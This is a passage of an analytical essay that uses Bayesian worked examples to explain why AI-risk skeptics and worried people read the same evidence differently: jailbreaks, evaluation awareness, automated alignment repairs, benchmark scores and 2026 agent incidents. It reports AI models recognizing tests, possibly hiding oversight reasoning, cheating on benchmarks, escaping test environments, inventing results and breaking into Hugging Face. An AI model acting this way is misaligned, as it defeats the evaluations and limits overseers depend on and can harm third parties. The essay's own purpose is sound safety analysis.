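A person's side in the debate does not fully determine how they read this evidence. Mikhail Samin is deeply worried about superintelligent AI, but he wrote in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that the difficulty of preventing jailbreaks "is not an argument of the x-risk community." He also thinks that successfully controlling weak systems is poor evidence about controlling superhuman ones. Someone who simply favored evidence for his own side would have accepted the argument from jailbreaks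 and rejected only the argument from successful control.

### The jailbreak calculation

The disputed claim in this invented example is that alignment is hard, meaning developers will struggle to give far stronger systems the values they intend. The background belief is that today's failures share a cause with the failures those systems would have. The table gives the probability that jailbreaks keep working in each case.

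| Background belief | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| No shared cause | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The first row fits the view that jailbreaks reveal a failure to instill values. The second row needs more defense, because it assigns a higher probability to lasting jailbreaks if alignment is easy. Belrose and Pope's view gives a reason for this. If jailbreaks work because models readily follow people's instructions, this could also make stronger systems easy to align.

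A concerned person is 80% sure of the shared cause and gives a 50% chance that alignment is hard. For this person, the probability of lasting jailbreaks is

- if alignment is hard: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82
- if alignment is easy: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48

The likelihood ratio is about 1.7, so the concerned person moves from 50% to 63%. A skeptic who starts at 5% and is 20% sure of the shared cause gets probabilities of 0.58 and 0.72, a ratio of about 0.8, which lowers their estimate to 4%. Both accept the table and follow Bayes' rule, but their estimates move further apart, as the two doctors' did after one test.

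With these numbers, people should become more worried if they are more than 37.5% sure of the shared cause and less worried if they are less sure, whatever their prior. Someone who was 90% confident that alignment is hard but only 20% sure of the shared cause would become 88% confident. So if background beliefs explain the split, worried people who doubt the shared cause should respond to jailbreaks as the skeptics do.

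The background belief can shift too. The skeptic's confidence in the shared cause falls from 20% to 12% because, given the skeptic's other beliefs, lasting jailbreaks were less likely with a shared cause than without one. The concerned person's confidence stays at 80%, so the two end up further apart on the background belief as well as on the main claim.

The next table shows how the result depends on the assumptions and on what the two people learn next.

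| What happens | Skeptic | Concerned person | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 5% | 50% | 2.9 |
| Jailbreaks keep working | 4% | 63% | 3.7 |
| The same, but without a shared cause jailbreaks have no bearing | 6% | 65% | 3.4 |
| Jailbreaks keep working, and both learn there is a shared cause | 11% | 69% | 2.9 |
| Jailbreaks keep working, and both learn there is none | 3% | 38% | 2.9 |
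| Jailbreaks stop working | 7% | 26% | 1.5 |

The third row replaces both 0.5 and 0.8 with 0.65, as someone would if they considered jailbreaks without a shared cause purely a security problem. Both people then become more worried, because doubting that evidence is relevant weakens its effect without reversing it. To become less worried, the skeptic has to think that lasting jailbreaks are a positive sign of control.

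The last row can be used to test whether a skeptic who claims to find lasting jailbreaks reassuring is being consistent. That skeptic should be slightly alarmed if jailbreaks disappeared, since this might mean that models had become harder to steer. A skeptic who would find both outcomes reassuring is violating Reflection.

The same check applies to people who are concerned about AI risk. According to the essay on inner misalignment, an end to jailbreaks would be only "some weak evidence" that alignment is easy, because success after years of trial and error is different from success at the start. That is fair if the earlier failures have already raised a person's estimate of the risk. But someone who thought jailbreaks had a good chance of stopping, and who would have become much more worried if they continued, can't treat their end as weak evidence. In the example, the end of jailbreaks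 should lower the concerned person's estimate from 50% to 26%.

### The finding that would bring the two together

Learning whether the shared cause exists would have the same effect on these two people as measuring the patient's blood sugar would have on the doctors. Their log-odds gap would return to 2.9 whether or not the cause exists.

Direct evidence would have to come from far stronger systems, which do not yet exist, but researchers can compare successive generations of models. If training that makes a model harder to jailbreak also reduces unprompted cheating, and this holds as models improve, the two problems probably have a common source. If jailbreaks become rare while unprompted cheating continues, the two more likely have separate sources.

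*models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* contains a dispute over a similar question. A critic argues that much of the misbehavior people see in ordinary use consists of habits that were rewarded in training and persist where they are useless. A researcher who studies such behavior replies that models adapt to what they predict the grader will reward. If the critic is right, the misbehavior would give little reason to expect stronger systems to plan against their developers. The researcher's explanation would give more reason, because a stronger system that pursues reward flexibly could use more dangerous means.

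The researcher accused the critic of defending "a particular prior" and complained that it was unclear what evidence would change the critic's mind. That is a charge of biased processing, and we can't tell from one exchange whether it is true. But both thought well of a study that tested whether models seek reward. The researcher cited it as rigorous evidence, and the critic called it very interesting.

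*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model gives the right output for the wrong reason. One example of this problem is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned only to run right. Results from such studies could narrow the dispute because, unlike another successful jailbreak, they are evidence about why a model misbehaves.

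### Clean test results

Good behavior can be as hard to interpret as bad behavior. Developers test a model by giving it opportunities to deceive or cheat, but the model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. They conclude that results from an easily recognized test are only conditionally valid. The scores measure how well models can recognize tests when asked directly, not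 how often they wonder about tests unprompted or change their behavior as a result.

Evidence on unprompted awareness comes from OpenAI's model o3. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, published a study with OpenAI on training models not to scheme. A follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examined an earlier stage of o3's training, before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment exercises. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

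More reasoning about grading or oversight did not always come with better behavior. In one test, where a high score would stop the model's deployment, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between the end of this stage and o3's release, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another, where the model was under pressure to falsify a log, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya acknowledge that they could not yet tell whether the second result meant o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down its reasoning about oversight.

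How much a passed test changes people's opinions depends on how likely they think a dangerous model is to recognize the test. Suppose a safe model passes a test 90% of the time. A dangerous model passes 90% of the time if it recognizes the test, and 30% if it doesn't. A skeptic gives a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, and a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognize the test. A concerned person puts these chances at 50% and 90%. After a pass, the skeptic's estimate that the model is dangerous falls to 2%, and the concerned person's falls to 48%. Both are less worried, but the gap between their log-odds has grown from 2.9 to 3.8, about as much as in the jailbreak example.

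If both then learned that a dangerous model would recognize the test 90% of the time, the skeptic would go back up to almost 5%, the concerned person would stay at 48%, and the gap would return to 2.9. Good measurements of evaluation awareness could therefore undo some of the separation that clean results cause. Nobody has such a figure, because a model's ability to recognize a test is not the probability that it will hide something. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

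*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. This is close to ambiguity in Dorst's sense, since an evaluator may not know how much confidence a clean result deserves even after seeing all the transcripts.

The evidence is also lopsided in the way Dorst's word searches were. When a model writes that a situation looks like a test, readers know to distrust its good behavior, but if it writes nothing, they can't tell whether it noticed. On Dorst's theory, people who search transcripts for signs that a model noticed a test could come to distrust passing results more and more, even if each step is reasonable. But a pass should make them more worried only if they think a dangerous model is more likely to pass than a safe one.

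### Successful repairs

Researchers can also train misbehavior away. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to find training methods that would correct ten kinds of failure in small open models. The failures included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with the user. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score on three to five public tests. The agents then built on the methods that had worked.

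For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behavior on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further checks still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In almost every case, they also reduced the failure in automated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents optimized for a single test, the improvement did not generalize.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on. But the agents had an advantage in this comparison, because they could try again after seeing their scores and their result was the best of about 150 attempts.

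Both camps can find support in the details. A skeptic can point to a related trial in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, and the released model scored 72%. A concerned person can point out that 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, involved cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught these cases, but say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. They also did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training, and their approach can't correct a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

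People who take jailbreaks as a serious warning about stronger systems should be more reassured when repairs like these work than people who dismiss jailbreaks as a problem of today's chatbots, which is awkward for both camps. Suppose that with a shared cause, the repairs have a 30% chance of succeeding if alignment is hard and an 80% chance if it is easy, and that without one the chance is 60% either way. If the repairs work, the concerned person, who is 80% sure of the shared cause, should lower their probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 32%. The skeptic, who is 20% sure, should go only from 5% to 4%, and so should not make much of the repairs.

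A concerned person can avoid this conclusion by arguing that training removes the symptoms and leaves the cause. MIRI says developers can only "patch local issues," with little insight into what caused them. The repaired models' success on unseen tests is some evidence against this, since a narrow patch should have failed. But a model that had learned to behave well whenever it suspected a test could also pass. Chen and colleagues addressed this worry, as far as they could measure it, by rejecting methods that increased evaluation awareness in their trial on Claude Opus 4.8. Samin can consistently discount the repairs, because he also expected weak systems to be manageable. But someone who counts every failure and no repair needs to explain why only the failures carry over to stronger systems.

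### When the laboratory is the source

Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell the models, and readers can take a seller's warning as candor or as marketing. On OpenAI's research blog, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. MIRI treats such statements as admissions, and quotes two OpenAI researchers who wrote in 2023 that they had no solution for controlling a potentially superintelligent AI. Marcus thought OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in read like marketing. A warning that reduces a company's sales is harder to explain as advertising than one that accompanies a product launch. A company's reassurances need the same caution as its warnings. When the government cut off access to Fable 5, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known,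 according to Willison's copy of the statement. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, though that doesn't make it false. Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Mitigate Alignment Failures* calls the repairs "early positive signals" and repeats their main limitations, but the company's science blog carries the study under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which promises more than "early positive signals" does.

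## How benchmark gains are read

Benchmark scores are evidence about how much models can do, whereas jailbreaks are evidence about how well developers can control them. People may disagree about what a benchmark score shows a model can do outside the test. Even if they agree on that, they may disagree about whether a more capable model makes catastrophe more likely.

### Two scores for one model

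ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The benchmark measures whether they finish and how few actions they need. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, for Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Across levels of reasoning effort, Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

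OpenAI had already complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerned its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Critics objected to how people used Astra's new score of 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had itself published, set that score against Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

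TNW's title goes too far, because the adapter lets Astra retain its earlier reasoning but does not solve the games. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher one is probably a better guide to what Astra can do in practice, since developers can give their own products this kind of memory.

Even a score of 99.9% leaves open how much Astra can do outside the benchmark. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but did not claim that Astra was AGI, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It did have to give up its expectation that models would keep needing more actions than people, because Astra, with the adapter,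 needed fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels.

### What to do with a model that cheats

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

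| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so METR's usual rule may underestimate Sol's skill. Counting cheating attempts as successes measures how often Sol gets a passing result by any means. Discarding those attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take 16 hours or more.

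METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. A Bayesian should likewise stay close to the prior when a measurement is only weakly informative.

Readers had already disagreed over earlier time horizons. After METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favors faster growth, treated the same result as a sign of growing autonomy in *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and asked whether companies would use it. Nathan Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost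 nothing from the measure about whether AI will bring disaster or abundance, partly because the tasks are artificial and don't involve other people.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) objected instead, in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been either real or a statistical artifact. But a wide interval is no reason to favor its lower end. Witkin's complaint about unrealistic tasks gives skeptics more support, because real work is probably harder than the tests.

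### How much AI speeds up AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

The company's estimates of its overall pace were less dramatic. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes its public August risk report, which said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report on the model, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

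Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace. If it did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at the same speed as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any further speedup would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

METR published a more independent estimate in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval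 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The system card for another model, Haiku 5.5, had listed a speedup of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, exaggerating its recent progress, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

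Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster. The evidence might not have settled the matter even if it had been published. METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations," and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. This comes close to ambiguity in Dorst's sense.

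Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He changed his views only slightly, because he already believed that progress was accelerating. He also reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who expected less should have changed their minds more, which would bring their views of capability closer to his.

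The technology writer Ramez Naam remains unconvinced in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that Anthropic's acceleration came partly from catching up with its competitors. He also cites company data on real research tasks. In these data, models succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

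Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. A researcher who hands a model many short tasks and corrects the failures may work much faster, even if the model cannot finish a long project alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from this kind of assistance. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against AI soon doing research by itself than against a doubling of Anthropic's pace.

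Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR inferred from an eightfold increase in code at Anthropic that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, but noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. Another METR study, covered in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, tested six models on speeding up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimized heavily. The two best achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The study did not include the newest models, so it is weak evidence about Anthropic's internal ones.

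### From capability to catastrophe

METR judged capability and danger separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In an invented example, a concerned person and a skeptic both give a 30% chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive by 2030. They agree that AI will cause a catastrophe only if this happens. The concerned person thinks catastrophe would then have a 40% chance, and the skeptic 0.5%. Each person's estimate of the risk is

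P(catastrophe) = P(transformative AI by 2030) × P(catastrophe | transformative AI by 2030)

so they start at 12% and 0.15%. A run of benchmark results then persuades both that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030. Their risk estimates double to 24% and 0.3%.

| Chance of transformative AI by 2030 | Concerned person's risk | Skeptic's risk | Gap in percentage points | Log-odds gap |
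|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 30% | 12% | 0.15% | 11.9 | 4.5 |
| Both say 60% | 24% | 0.3% | 23.7 | 4.7 |
| Concerned person says 60%, skeptic stays at 30% | 24% | 0.15% | 23.9 | 5.3 |
| Both are certain | 40% | 0.5% | 39.5 | 4.9 |

The gap in percentage points doubles, although the skeptic and the concerned person agree completely about capability and neither has reasoned badly. The gap would be almost the same if the skeptic had dismissed the results. Even certainty that transformative AI was coming would raise the skeptic's estimate from 0.3% to only 0.5%, whereas adopting the concerned person's view of its dangers would raise it to 24%.

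The gap in log-odds also grows slightly. Before the results, the skeptic expects transformative AI in about 30% of the futures without a catastrophe, compared with about 20% for the concerned person. Signs that transformative AI is coming are therefore slightly weaker evidence of catastrophe for the skeptic, with a likelihood ratio of 2.0 rather than 2.3.

This calculation assumes that the results don't change how dangerous either person thinks transformative AI would be, but they might. If AI is speeding up its own development, developers may have less time to make it safe, and the concerned person could reasonably raise their estimate of the danger from 40% to 50%, for a total risk of 30%. The skeptic might expect AI to speed up safety research even more and lower their estimate from 0.5% to 0.2%. The agents that found repairs for misbehaving models could suggest this. The skeptic's total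 risk would then fall from 0.15% to 0.12%. The two would have diverged in the strict sense, though both had doubled their estimates of the chance of transformative AI. This happens only if the skeptic's estimate of the danger falls by more than half.

A new model can also come with evidence about its safety. OpenAI reports that in a test modeled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never went beyond its authorized target, whereas Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time. Someone who takes this at face value should think capable models are becoming easier to control. But when METR evaluated Sol, it found the openness of Sol's misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By that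 reasoning, Astra's result is less reassuring than it first seems.

### What saturated benchmarks settle

Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models are saturating tests within months that were meant to stay difficult for years, scoring so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. These gains have settled some arguments about capability. For example, it is hard to maintain that models cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar game now that Astra has finished nearly all of ARC-AGI-3 with fewer actions than most people need.

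Much of the argument about capability is now about work that is harder to score. Naam accepts that models do well on benchmarks but disputes that this carries over to real research. ARC Prize is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, and such tests could narrow that dispute.

Clear results about capability should matter most to people who think AI would be dangerous but doubt it is coming soon. A second invented skeptic also puts the risk at 0.15%, but gives transformative AI by 2030 only a 0.375% chance, and catastrophe a 40% chance if it arrives. Convincing this person that the chance of transformative AI is 60% would take much stronger evidence than the first skeptic needed, but it would raise their estimate of the risk to 24%, the same as the concerned person's. As the evidence of capability improves, these skeptics should become rarer. The remaining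 skeptics would mostly expect powerful AI to go well, so higher scores alone would give them little reason to change their minds.

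## How accidents and near misses are read

Skeptics who expect powerful AI to go well can learn more from accidents than from benchmark scores. But most accidents are not catastrophes, so people worried about AI risk can point to the failure while skeptics point to the limited harm.

*Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns* (Plous, 1991) reports three studies in which supporters and opponents of a technology read identical accounts of breakdowns that had not become catastrophes. Supporters focused on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents focused on the fact that the breakdown had happened at all. In the experiment that Jern and colleagues discuss, participants read about a real nuclear power breakdown that ended safely. Afterwards, supporters were more certain that nuclear power is safe, and opponents were more certain that it is unsafe.

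Plous blamed biased processing for the polarization. If that is right, the bias need not be extreme. A single contained breakdown is mixed evidence, because something failed but the failure was contained. Readers would move apart if they merely gave less weight to the half they disliked.

### A rational reading of the same result

Jern and colleagues suggest that Plous's two groups may have had different worldviews. People with a "fault-tolerant" worldview think breakdowns are inevitable but usually end safely, so they would expect a contained breakdown at a safe plant. People with a "fault-free" worldview regard every breakdown as dangerous, so they would expect such a breakdown at an unsafe plant. Jern and colleagues only sketch this explanation, but an invented example shows how it could work.

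Suppose that

yearly risk of disaster = P(fault in a year) × P(safeguards fail, given a fault)

A supporter of the technology is sure that the chance of a fault is 30%, but unsure how good the safeguards are. An opponent is sure that the safeguards fail half the time, but unsure how common faults are. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), is a convenient way to describe this uncertainty. It works like a record of *a* cases in which something happened and *b* cases in which it didn't. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and each new case adds 1 to *a* or *b*.

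The supporter's belief about safeguard failure is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, so the supporter puts the yearly risk at 3%. The opponent's belief about faults is Beta(2, 8), with a mean of 20%, so the opponent puts the risk at 10%. Then a fault occurs and the safeguards contain it.

- The supporter's Beta(1, 9) becomes Beta(1, 10). The chance of safeguard failure drops to 9.1%, and the yearly risk to 2.7%.
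- The opponent's Beta(2, 8) becomes Beta(3, 8). The chance of a fault rises to 27.3%, and the yearly risk to 13.6%.

Each learns only from the part of the event they were unsure about, and Plous's readers on their side focused on the same part. The table compares this event with the others that could have happened that year.

| What happens | Supporter's risk | Opponent's risk | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
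| Before the year begins | 3% | 10% | 1.3 |
| A fault, contained | 2.7% | 13.6% | 1.7 |
| No fault | 3% | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| A fault, not contained | 5.5% | 13.6% | 1.0 |

Only the contained fault drives them apart. Both people obey Reflection, because each person's possible risks average out to the risk they started with.

The example depends on each person being certain about one factor. Suppose someone gives a fault a 20% chance and safeguard failure a 10% chance, and is as unsure about both as the opponent and the supporter each are about one. A contained fault raises this person's estimate of the yearly risk from 2% to 2.5%, even though they started out less worried than the supporter. With this much uncertainty about both factors, a contained fault is reassuring only to people who thought the chance of a fault was above about 48%. People who trust a technology are therefore justified in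 finding a contained fault reassuring only if they also expected faults.

A long run of contained faults should make both people less certain of their starting beliefs. After one every year for ten years, the supporter's estimate would have fallen to 1.5% and the opponent's would have risen to 30%. But under the opponent's view of the safeguards, ten containments in a row had a 1 in 1,024 chance, and under the supporter's view of faults, ten such years in a row had a chance of about six in a million. Anyone who started out nearly sure of either view, but left a little room for doubt, would have revised it by then.

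### Why near misses usually reassure

Research suggests that people tend to react to near misses in the same direction. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* reports that people are much more likely to find a near miss reassuring than alarming. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers fail to learn from near misses because they judge them to be successes and so feel safer. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies in which risk professionals, like members of the public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

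How people describe the event to themselves can reverse this. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but did more to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

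Tinsley and her colleagues call the reassurance people take from near misses illegitimate. They define a near miss as a good outcome that depended on chance, and someone who already knows the odds learns nothing about them from one lucky result. But nobody knows the odds that an AI accident will turn into a catastrophe, so a mild outcome can be weak evidence that those odds are low.

People also differ in how they interpret near misses in general. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 people recruited online, that measures whether a person tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or resilience. The scores predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. Two AI experts could therefore disagree about an accident partly because they tend to interpret near misses differently,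 and not only because of their views on AI.

### What nuclear disasters did to opinion

Real disasters have not clearly produced the pattern Plous found. Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015), in *Reconciling nuclear risk*, report that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, support for nuclear power collapsed in Japan, opposition rose and stayed higher in Germany and Switzerland, and support in the UK fell only moderately and briefly. They also describe a survey, taken after Chernobyl, of people living near a British nuclear power station. Attitudes there became slightly more negative overall, and people who favored nuclear power were less likely to call the accident catastrophic.

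About a month after Fukushima, Jones and colleagues asked 140 volunteers from the University of Sheffield to design an electricity supply for the UK from five sources, none of which could provide more than half. The volunteers gave nuclear power about the same share as a separate group had a year earlier, though comparing two different groups cannot show how any individual changed. Supporters kept their view mainly by stressing that the UK needed nuclear power. Someone can believe that and still admit that nuclear power is more dangerous than they had thought, so stable support does not prove that beliefs about safety were stable.

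Jones and colleagues summarize earlier research on how supporters of nuclear power defended their position after Chernobyl. Supporters made four kinds of argument, any of which can be correct. They called the accident rare, said it had little relevance to the UK, emphasized the benefits of nuclear power, or argued that the accident would do long-term good, for example through stricter regulation.

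### Were the 2026 incidents contained?

Plous's readers knew that the breakdown had ended safely, but people disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident did. In its first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, OpenAI said that Hugging Face had "detected and contained" the attack. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten that the attack had succeeded completely and that the AI had then gone back to its exam.

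Later findings made the fault look larger. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) described agents using an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack over several days. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat on their tests, and some sacrificed their own results for the group. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, agents had been hacking through other systems for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and nobody had realized what they were doing.

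The safeguards meant to keep the agents inside the test environment therefore failed. The agents' narrow aim may have limited the harm. OpenAI said they were "hyper-focused" on solving the test, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. Someone who thinks a future system could have a more dangerous aim should see this as luck and take little comfort from it, while someone who thinks AI systems will generally stick to their assigned task can reasonably take more.

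The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the investigators' terms and confined them to the week of the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the records, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Their report is therefore stronger evidence for the misbehavior it documents than for the absence of anything worse.

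OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" to solve hard tasks. This moved the company closer to the concerned reading, though it still treats the behavior as a problem it can study and correct.

Other developers had similar trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that a METR report in May had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping test environments or inventing results. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organizations during cybersecurity tests.

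In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is a clearer case of a safeguard working, because testing revealed the problem before the public had the model. It is also evidence that the problem persisted after the July incident.

As people learn of more of these incidents, they have less room to disagree about how common faults are. New incidents should then mainly change both camps' views of how well the safeguards work, and a well-contained fault should reassure both. In the invented example, an opponent who was no longer certain that safeguards fail half the time would start to respond like the supporter. But the systems keep changing, and a record of containing today's agents may be weak evidence that stronger ones can be contained. People who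 accept Alexander's cancer analogy will not find a long record of mild incidents very reassuring.

### Reactions from July to September

Some of the sharpest disagreement was about policy. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that many people saw the break-in as a sign of worse attacks to come once models that anyone can download catch up. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had announced an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyberdefense. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said the incident "proves a point we've long believed" about developing AI safety in the open. His company benefits from open models, so he had a reason to say this whatever he had learned from the incident.

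Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closer to reporting a change of mind. On July 21 he called the break-in "a significant security incident." In an interview soon afterwards, which Astral Codex Ten discusses, he said it was the first such incident he had felt "viscerally." He also said that OpenAI had paused training and that developers might have to slow the pace of AI. Pausing training costs money, which makes his alarm more credible than a statement alone would. But he did not say that he now thought extinction more likely, and a company can pause training just to fix its security.

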